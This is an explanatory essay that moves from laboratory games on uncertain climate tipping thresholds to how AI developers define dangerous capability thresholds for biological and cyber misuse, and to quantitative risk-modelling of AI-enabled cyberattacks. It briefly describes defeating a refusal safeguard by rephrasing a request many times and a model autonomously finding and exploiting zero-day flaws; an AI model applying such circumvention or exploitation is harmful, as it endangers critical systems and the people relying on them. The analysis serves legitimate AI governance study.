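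In the 2014 study, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group, much as one country's emission cuts benefit all countries. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Each player also had a separate €20, so nobody went home in debt.

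Players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. They then bought chips in a single round, all at the same time. In one treatment, they knew the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, they knew only a range, and a computer picked the threshold at random from that range after the purchases. Ten groups played each treatment.

| Threshold (chips) | Average group total | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
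|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had a 30 to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 55% | None |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 46% | None |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 18% | 1 of 10 had a 7% chance; the others had none |

The expected threshold was 150 in every treatment. Widening the range from 145–155 to 140–160 turned frequent success into complete failure.

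### One player's incentives

Suppose nine players buy 15 chips each, for a total of 135, and the tenth knows that the threshold is 150. If she also buys 15, she spends €6, keeps €5 and receives €7.50 from the group's 150 chips, so she ends with €12.50. If she buys none, she keeps €11 and receives €6.75 from the others' chips, but she loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. That leaves her with €2.75, so her best choice is to buy her share.

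That holds only if she trusts the others to buy chips too. If nobody else buys any, her 20 cannot reach 150, and each one costs more than the €0.05 it pays her, so she should buy none. The group has two stable outcomes, one safe and one disastrous, and no player can gain by changing her choice alone in either. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Everyone prefers the safe outcome, so the players only need enough trust to choose it together.

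Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the other nine players buy all 20 of their chips. If she does the same, the group reaches 200 and is safe, and she has spent all €11 and receives €10 from the chips. If she leaves out one expensive chip, she saves €1 and gives up €0.05. The chance of catastrophe also rises by one percentage point, which costs her €0.15 on average, so her expected gain is €0.80. The same is true of each of her other nine expensive chips, so leaving out all ten raises her expected payoff from €10 to €18.

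The other players can make the same calculation. If they all leave out their expensive chips, the group has only 100 chips and catastrophe is almost certain. Even the cheap chips are then no longer worth buying, so a purely selfish player would buy none. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by contributing less, but all of them end up worse off when everyone does so. Competing AI developers may be similarly tempted to leave costly precautions to their rivals.

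A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. If the range is R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the player who buys it. She also receives €0.05 for the chip itself. An expensive chip is therefore worth buying if

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that R can be at most about 15.8. The range from 145 to 155 is 10 chips wide, so an expensive chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer. The range from 140 to 160 is 20 chips wide, and the same chip is worth only €0.80, less than it costs.

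In this game, then, cooperation could survive an uncertainty of about 5% on either side of the expected threshold. That figure depends on the payoffs: if the loss were €30 instead of €15, players could tolerate a range twice as wide. Even with a range of 100 to 200, real players bought about eight chips each, whereas the theory predicts they would buy none.

### From the laboratory to a treaty

Barrett and Dannenberg apply their model loosely to carbon dioxide. Evidence from past climates suggests that the polar ice sheets tipped between 350 and 550 parts per million. If the damage were severe enough, countries as a group would do best to stay at 350. Countries acting separately would probably pass 550 unless the damage was also large relative to the uncertainty. The atmospheric concentration averaged about 427 in 2025. Barrett told Climate Central, a climate news and research organisation,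 that scientists could never reduce the uncertainty to near zero, which is roughly what his model requires.

The students played for real only once, but countries negotiate repeatedly, so Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds, in groups of six. Each player had $40 and lost 90% of whatever they had left if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance, compared with a near-zero chance in the one-shot game with a range of 100 to 200.

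Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 made no real difference. One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 significantly increased contributions in the remaining rounds, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe was 61%. With only ten groups per treatment, the difference between 61% and 42% was not statistically significant. Most groups with the narrower warning aimed for about $120, the middle of the range. Paying another $2 per player would have eliminated the risk, but only two of the ten groups paid enough to do that.

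The groups in the 2014 study faced the same costs and the same loss, so the width of the range is the best explanation for the collapse in cooperation. But these games cannot show how precisely scientists would have to locate a real tipping point before governments acted. The players had equal resources and knew the odds exactly, and any loss came within the hour. Countries differ in wealth and exposure, and today's governments would pay to prevent harm that falls mostly on their successors. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold at all. Talk of "dangerous" warming may therefore have helped, even though nobody knows at what temperature warming becomes dangerous.

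### Goals without automatic consequences

The temperature limits have given governments a common goal. Countries consider them when they write their climate pledges, and researchers calculate how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before warming exceeds each limit. In its 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming, the IPCC stressed the need to stay below that limit.

The Paris Agreement does not oblige countries to do anything when warming reaches 1.5 °C. Each country sets its own pledge, and Hurlstone and colleagues note that the pledges add up to less than the goal requires. Greenhouse gas emissions averaged 54.6 billion tonnes a year from 2015 to 2024, a record for any decade, though Forster and colleagues see signs that growth in carbon dioxide emissions is slowing. Agreeing on temperature limits was not enough to bring emissions down, but nobody can observe what emissions would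 have been without the limits, so they may still have had some effect.

As warming approached the 1.5 °C limit, officials changed what it meant to meet it. In November 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an overshoot "as small, as short, and as safe as possible", with warming back below 1.5 °C by the end of the century, Newswav reported. *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025) argues that the length of an overshoot affects the risk of tipping. But like the original limit, the new goal has no automatic consequence if it is missed.

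Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restrict trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty. This gives each country a reason to join once enough others have. The restriction depends on whether a country has joined, which anyone can check, rather than on how close the ozone layer is to some critical level.

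## How AI companies define dangerous capabilities

One condition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that an AI model could "significantly help" a science graduate make a biological weapon. This is much harder to check than whether a country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which anyone can look up. Better tests would help, but two testers with identical results could still disagree about what counts as significant.

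A full definition of a dangerous capability has five parts: what the model can do, who it helps, what those people could do without it, how much harm could result, and what the company does in response. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define these parts differently, and each company leaves some of them vague.

### The current wording

The definitions below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (in force since 8 July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). "Uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A "hardened" system is one whose owners have strengthened it against attack. A "zero-day exploit" is an attack through a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Google DeepMind groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as "CBRN".

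| Threshold | Ability | Who gets help | Baseline | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Keep or improve current protections |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Substitute for scarce experts | A well-resourced team | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers |
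| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Meaningful help to create a known threat | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 | More frequent terror attacks | Security controls; safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Help to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or full production of a biological threat without humans | Experts, or nobody | Not stated | Possibly millions of deaths | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
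| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Risk review before release; stronger security |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Removal of bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Not stated | Not stated | More attacks, with defenders losing ground | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model itself in large-scale internal use |
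| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Anyone; the model works alone | Not stated | Catastrophe caused by a single actor | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Sufficient uplift with high-impact attacks | Not stated | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Risk review before release; stronger security |

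Anthropic has no cyber threshold. All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, which raise separate questions about self-reinforcing progress.

The baseline determines how much of an attacker's success to attribute to the model. Companies that state a baseline fix it in the past. Comparing each model with the previous one instead could miss a large cumulative increase in risk. If five successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, no single release would look alarming, but the total increase would be ten points. A fixed baseline becomes harder to test over time, however. Testing what novices could do with the tools of 2021 now requires keeping them away from the AI that many search engines build into their results.

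### What counts as significant help

If 2 in 100 small groups of science graduates could make a working biological weapon without an AI model, and 4 in 100 could with one, the model would double their chance of success but add only two percentage points. Anthropic gives no figure for deciding whether this help is significant. Two points would matter a great deal if thousands of groups were likely to try, but much less if only three were.

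Anthropic uses the same word in its standard for safeguards, which recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. One undefined word therefore helps determine both when a model needs protections and when those protections are good enough. OpenAI similarly leaves "meaningful" undefined in its phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance", though "counterfactual" makes clear that help people could have found elsewhere does not count.

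"Basic technical backgrounds" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, while OpenAI requires a basic background that is "relevant". A model might give instructions that a microbiology graduate can follow but a software engineer cannot, because growing bacteria takes practice. That model would meet OpenAI's definition, since microbiology is clearly relevant. Under Anthropic's definition, both people have the right kind of degree, so the answer depends on whether the model must help most such graduates or only some. In a trial with volunteers, the result could depend on which graduates the testers recruited.

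The two companies' thresholds also cover different stages of an attack. OpenAI's High level requires help with creating a threat, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires help with creating or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it. A model that could teach a novice to make a toxin but not to spread it would cross OpenAI's threshold and might not cross Anthropic's.

Their standards for harm differ as well. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would qualify. Anthropic explains "catastrophic" with examples such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, which a known chemical weapon is unlikely to cause. Read strictly, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons would cover very few of them, so the company presumably means something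 broader.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is much more specific. It applies if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, "a small number" could mean hundreds, and "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

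These details settle many borderline cases. A model that could design a new pathogen would fall short of the threshold if the team still had to recruit a leading specialist to work out how to spread the pathogen, but would cross it if the team could manage that step alone. Nobody can safely or legally run the full experiment, so testers have to infer from smaller tasks whether a model crosses the threshold. A precise definition makes it easier to choose those tasks, but testers still need to use judgement.

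### What counts as "many hardened" systems

OpenAI has already had to apply its hardest cyber definition, the one for its Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can develop working zero-day exploits, whatever the severity of the flaw, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" "without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many", or how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

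In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the evidence included benchmarks and expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

A flaw in one widely used product, such as a browser or an operating system, can expose many critical systems at once, because the product may run on millions of computers, including some in hospitals and power companies. OpenAI described the ability as working "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than "without human intervention" because it allows occasional human help.

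Here the loose reading led to more caution, because OpenAI applied its top level to evidence that a literal reader might have found insufficient. Under the same wording, the company could also have waited until Astra had broken into ten products, or fifty. The decision rests on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject.

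The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High level for cyber as vague and objects that it requires "automating" attacks, since AI could make human hackers far more dangerous before replacing them. OpenAI's definition covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, "including by automating" them, so automation could be read as either an example or a requirement. A model that made each human hacker twenty times faster would qualify only under the first reading.

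### A model that crosses one cyber threshold and not another

Suppose a model can break into the network of a reasonably well-defended small company without human help, steal its data and demand a ransom, but fails against banks, power companies and government agencies. If criminals would carry out 1,000 such attacks a year without generative AI and 5,000 with this model, and each attack causes an average of $100,000 in harm, the additional harm is 4,000 × $100,000, or $400 million a year.

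This model reaches OpenAI's High level because it automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, so OpenAI would have to put safeguards in place before releasing it. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on additional expected harm at severe scale. If Google DeepMind defined "severe" as OpenAI does, the harm would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and $400 million would be far too little. Google DeepMind has a lower tier for CBRN models that could cause "significant but not severe" harm, but none for cyber, so this model would cross none of its cyber thresholds.

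A hypothetical model automates nothing, but its excellent advice to a skilled team planning to attack a national power grid raises the yearly chance of a $500 billion blackout from 1% to 3%. If OpenAI's High level requires automation, this more dangerous model does not reach it.

Google DeepMind's wording can be read in two ways. The additional expected harm is 2% of $500 billion, or $10 billion a year. The model again falls short if that expected harm must itself be severe, but it crosses the threshold if it only has to make a severe disaster more likely. The second reading makes more sense, because the first would exclude most rare disasters, but the definition allows both.

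The difference between the two companies' wording matters even when both measure a model perfectly. Testers can check whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold by giving it targets to attack. Applying Google DeepMind's threshold also requires estimating how many criminals would use the model, what they would attack and how well defenders would respond. These estimates bring the threshold closer to the harm people care about, but they also mean that a model can cross it without changing. If software makers began to fix flaws twice as fast, for example, the expected harm would fall, and a model could drop back below the threshold.

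Google DeepMind partly avoids this problem by setting "alert thresholds", which are meant to give a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level and may draw on test results and expert assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and prepares a response. Google DeepMind therefore also relies on tests of ability day to day, but its decision that a model has reached the dangerous level still depends on an estimate of harm.

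### Meta's outcomes and xAI's numbers

Meta ties its threshold more closely to harm than Google DeepMind does, since the threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that could help attack a power grid would cross it only if no rival company had already released something equally useful to attackers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also consider rivals, but in deciding how to respond to dangerous capabilities rather than in defining them. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only after rigorously confirming the release and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may treat a rival's similar model with weaker protections as a reason to consider its own release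 less risky. Keeping rivals out of the definition is better for outsiders because they can still see that a model has crossed the threshold, even if the company then does less about it.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, chose numbers. In its August 2025 policy, it set a limit on how often a model could answer a set of restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and still be fit for release. The limit was one in twenty. Two readers could easily agree on whether a model had met it.

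But this number measures how reliably a model refuses, not what it can do, so a weak model that answered everything would fail a test that a highly capable model would pass by usually refusing. A low rate also doesn't guarantee much protection against a persistent user. If each rephrased request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting at least one.

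### How the definitions have changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models Anthropic tested and the level it considered dangerous, and for using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities. Version 2.0 replaced both with general requirements in October 2024. Anthropic said the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

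On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. A critic could rightly say that the company deleted a rule it had failed to follow, and the company could rightly reply that it should never have written a number it could not justify. Removing the number made the policy reflect more accurately what testers knew, but it also took away something outsiders could check.

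Anthropic has changed the substance of its weapons definitions. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its policy added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The current policy covers only chemical and biological weapons, and it separates known weapons from novel ones. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold again "to better track the threat model of concern".

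The split makes sense because the main worry with known weapons is that a model could help many unskilled people, while with novel weapons it is that a model could provide the one kind of expertise a capable team lacks. Safeguards that are enough to stop an unskilled person may therefore fail against a funded laboratory.

Anthropic's planned response does not fully reflect this difference. For novel weapons, the company promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses. For the industry as a whole, it recommends a higher standard, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to succeed. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to that standard alone, because developers with weaker protections might then set the pace of AI development. Similar reasoning led it to drop an earlier promise to pause.

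Anthropic dropped cyber from its list in version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026. In version 2.2, cyber was a category the company was still assessing, so Anthropic did not remove a working threshold. It can also point out that the policy covers only the catastrophic risks the company considers most central, and that it has other rules for the rest.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives another reason to treat misuse as less urgent. A company that serves a model over the internet can withdraw it, and people would probably notice small attacks before large ones. That argument is weaker for a fast, automated attack on critical systems, which might do its damage before anyone withdrew the model, and it fails if someone steals the weights. Anthropic's policy has no definition that an outsider could use to judge whether an Anthropic model had reached a cyber level comparable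 to Astra's.

OpenAI made the largest changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had used four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and kept only the top two because the others had played no part in its decisions. It now tracks a category of risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. If nobody can yet measure a severe danger, OpenAI researches it further but sets no threshold for it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the new version covers only specific, measurable threats.

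*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that the removed Low and Medium levels may have had no function, since OpenAI was willing to release Medium models anyway. But it argues that the levels had helped people place models on a scale. Removing them took away no safeguard, but it did take away information, because a model approaching High would previously have had a published rating that showed some movement.

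OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research category. It reasoned that a nuclear weapon requires scarce materials and classified expertise, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. These are sensible reasons for not setting a threshold, but being unable to study the risk fully does not reduce it.

Google DeepMind has moved in both directions. In September 2025, it sharpened its critical levels to single out the threats that warrant the strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added a lower tier for CBRN, called a "tracked capability level". This clearly strengthens the framework, because a model that could contribute to a serious but not catastrophic attack now triggers a review. The company announced the new tier in a note on its existing web page. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this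 was the only version of the framework without a press release.

One way to tell whether a revision weakens a policy is to check whether a model that would have triggered a response under the old wording still would. OpenAI's removal of the Low and Medium levels passes this test, and Google DeepMind's new tier makes more models trigger a response. Anthropic's removal of the sixfold buffer does worse, because a model could now come closer to a threshold before the company had to act. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and explains its changes, which makes them easier to criticise than if it quietly replaced one document with another.

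### Scores for twelve policies

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much these policies commit companies to do. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 scores, and published each score with quotations from the policy, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

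The researchers also calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, which they call the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who makes decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, such as safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |

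The gap in governance is the hardest to excuse, because companies can borrow audits and independent risk officers from other industries, and some AI developers already have parts of such a system. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company would reach only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk analysis may depend on methods researchers are still developing, so a company could not close this gap just by copying its rivals.

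Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. The American aviation standard, for example, specifies both a severity (catastrophic failure) and a probability (one in a billion flight-hours). OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives numbers for severity but no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1% yearly chance of thousands of deaths. Google DeepMind promises to reduce risk to "an acceptable level" and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

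Under the study's criteria, a company should then translate its risk tolerance into two measurable conditions, one for a model's capabilities and one for its safeguards. For example, it might promise that if a model raised novices' success at a laboratory task by ten percentage points, its safeguards would have to stop expert testers in at least 99 of 100 attempts. The company would also have to show why meeting that safeguard standard kept the risk within its tolerance. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can judge whether the standard is too strict or too lax.

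Anthropic defends its lack of detail by arguing that AI is developing too fast for anyone to specify in advance which tests and safeguards will be appropriate. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also acknowledge that their scoring was partly subjective and assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

Some of the scores are now out of date. METR's comparison of the same twelve developers' policies lists version 2.2 for Anthropic, version 3.0 for Google DeepMind and version 2 for OpenAI. Anthropic has since published five versions. It now promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, a public review by outside experts, which could raise its governance score. But for future models, it now calls for "a strong argument" that risk is low instead of listing required safeguards.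 That could lower its treatment score, because developers score higher for specifying safeguards in advance.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own risk tiers for cyber and CBRN and explains how the company complies with new laws. It does not replace the definitions in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls "the foundation" of its approach.

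In 2025, OpenAI expected to update that framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. OpenAI promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the 2025 definition when it placed Astra at the Critical level.

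## Setting thresholds by how much harm is tolerable

A developer could avoid arguing over words such as "meaningful" and "severe" by first deciding how much harm it would accept, then working out which abilities would cause more than that. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue for this approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). One of their examples is a rule that the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

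Such a rule limits the harm itself, which makes different risks comparable. A company that writes each capability threshold separately may tolerate far more expected harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. With comparable limits, it can spend its safety budget where it will do the most good. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at a risk estimate and then decide it is acceptable.

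The main objection is still that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. This is partly because companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on who wants to cause harm and how capable they are.

Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. The company first chooses a risk threshold, then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm and estimates how likely each step is. Finally, it finds the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the risk threshold, and makes that level its capability threshold. Day to day, the company tests the model's abilities against the capability threshold. US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way, to judge whether power plants need new safety requirements.

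The total risk that a limit allows depends on whether it applies to each hazard separately or to all of them together. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. An AI developer that split biological risk into ten scenarios and applied the same limit to each would tolerate ten times as much total risk as one that applied that limit to all ten together.

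### From an argument to a method

Much of the work since 2024 has gone into building risk models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed severity scales with levels such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths, so that assessors could compare different kinds of harm.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a full procedure in six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into stages, estimate the harm without AI, choose test scores that indicate a model's ability, estimate how much AI changes each stage, and combine the results. Where data are missing, the method relies on a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. A computer then draws many random values from the experts' ranges, so the result is also a range.

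*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied this method to nine cyberattack scenarios. Because experts are scarce, a panel of nine estimated AI's effect on only one scenario. The other estimates came from language models standing in for experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

Company practice has changed less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes risk estimates for frontier AI as mostly qualitative. When developers give numbers, they often base them on expert opinion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that companies still use capability thresholds in place of likelihood and severity, and that they measure added risk against inconsistent baselines. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use "state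 of the art" risk modelling. But there is no consensus on what the state of the art is, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

### The cyber calculation

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues carried the method through to a dollar figure for cyberattacks. They wanted a minimum standard that auditors could apply to every company. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They do this with and without AI, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences:

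added harm = s × Σ (N<sub>AI</sub> × P<sub>AI</sub> × h<sub>AI</sub> − N<sub>0</sub> × P<sub>0</sub> × h<sub>0</sub>)

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success and h is the harm per success. The subscript 0 marks the values without AI, and Σ sums over all kinds of attack. The factor s depends on how widely the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through an online service and 2 for weights that anyone can download, because users can copy downloaded weights and remove the model's safeguards.

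The starting point is the harm that cybercrime already does, which *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for global spending on cybersecurity. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, but many never report.

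Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, would lead to 10% more attempts, or 5,000. They assume 60% of these would succeed, because the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten runs. The added harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

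The same calculation for all ten kinds of attack gives these totals:

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Yearly harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud; ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Zero-day attacks on hardened organisations; attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
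| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | About $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a benchmark for tolerable harm. Public access would add an estimated $67.9 billion of harm a year, so the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of public access ($1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion) to meet the benchmark. On the same assumptions, ordinary safety filters would leave $39.3 billion of added harm a year. Limiting access to vetted customers would leave $0.32 billion, well within the benchmark.

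Apart from the $500 billion, almost all these inputs are illustrative assumptions, including the 50,000 ransomware attempts. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, and the release factors have no source. Vetted access passes because the authors assume that vetting would remove more than 99% of the harm from the six most common kinds of attack. If vetting let through just over three times as much harm as they assume, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. They describe the required cut in exposure as a target for auditors to check and do not claim that any existing safeguard meets it.

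### How far one assumption moves the answer

If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, the added harm falls to $13.6 billion, and the developer can allow about 7.4% of public exposure. If it costs $1 trillion, the added harm is $135.8 billion and the limit is about 0.7%. Public access exceeds the benchmark in both cases, but the required strength of the safeguards differs by a factor of ten.

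The table also assumes that existing criminals carry on without AI, so it counts only the extra attacks. If existing criminals also used the model, and succeeded as often as the newcomers at the six most common kinds of attack, the added harm would rise from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion. The calculation also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. If better defences cancelled three quarters of the added harm in the table's first two rows, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

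The model's hacking ability makes surprisingly little difference to the estimated harm. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, nearly all of it from phishing, malware, fraud and attacks on small firms. Both models' estimates are so far above the $1 billion benchmark that it cannot help in choosing a threshold between them. Anterola and colleagues accept that their proposed trigger, which is based on whether a model can complete such an attack, does not depend on the dollar figures. Their calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model than for setting a capability threshold.

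### A year of attacks and a single catastrophe

The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law, where it applies to damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is an annual total. Most of that total comes from attacks that cost far less than $1 billion each, such as phishing at $10,000 per attack. Anterola and colleagues point out this mismatch and use the legal figure only as an order of magnitude.

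A like-for-like comparison gives a very different result, because only two of the ten kinds of attack cost at least $1 billion on average: disruption of critical infrastructure and a compromise on a national scale. Based on the paper's inputs, Mythos Preview would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two kinds a year, or one every 380 years. It would also add about one successful attack through suppliers every three years. These attacks cost $500 million on average, and some might cost more than $1 billion, but the average doesn't show how many.

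If a stronger model let newcomers succeed at the four most sophisticated kinds of attack as often as experts already do, the yearly total would rise by only 5%, to about $71 billion. But an extra attack on critical infrastructure or a whole country would succeed about every seven years instead of every 380. A limit on total harm would barely reflect this change, which matters most for catastrophic risk. The change may come soon, since OpenAI concluded six weeks after the paper appeared that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems.

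One solution is to set a separate limit for large single events and make it stricter as the events get larger. The Dutch nuclear industry allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter when the number of deaths increases tenfold.

Researchers can also model one rare event in detail, as *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* does for self-spreading programs that destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. The paper identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", which spread through widely used software without any action by users. Unlike the yearly total, this gives developers a specific ability to test for.

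### Why biological risk yields no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons, counting casualties instead of dollars, but could not defend a number. For cyberattacks, researchers can count breaches, survey victims and run simulations, and new data can show that an estimate is wrong. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that researchers have no record from which to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the likely harm.

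Even modest uncertainty about each factor makes an estimate of expected deaths useless as a limit. Suppose the number of attempts could be anywhere from one in ten years to ten a year, the chance of success from 0.01% to 1%, and the deaths per successful attempt from 1,000 to 1 million. Expected deaths would then lie between 0.01 and 100,000 a year. Experts could narrow these ranges, but no record of attacks would show whether they were right.

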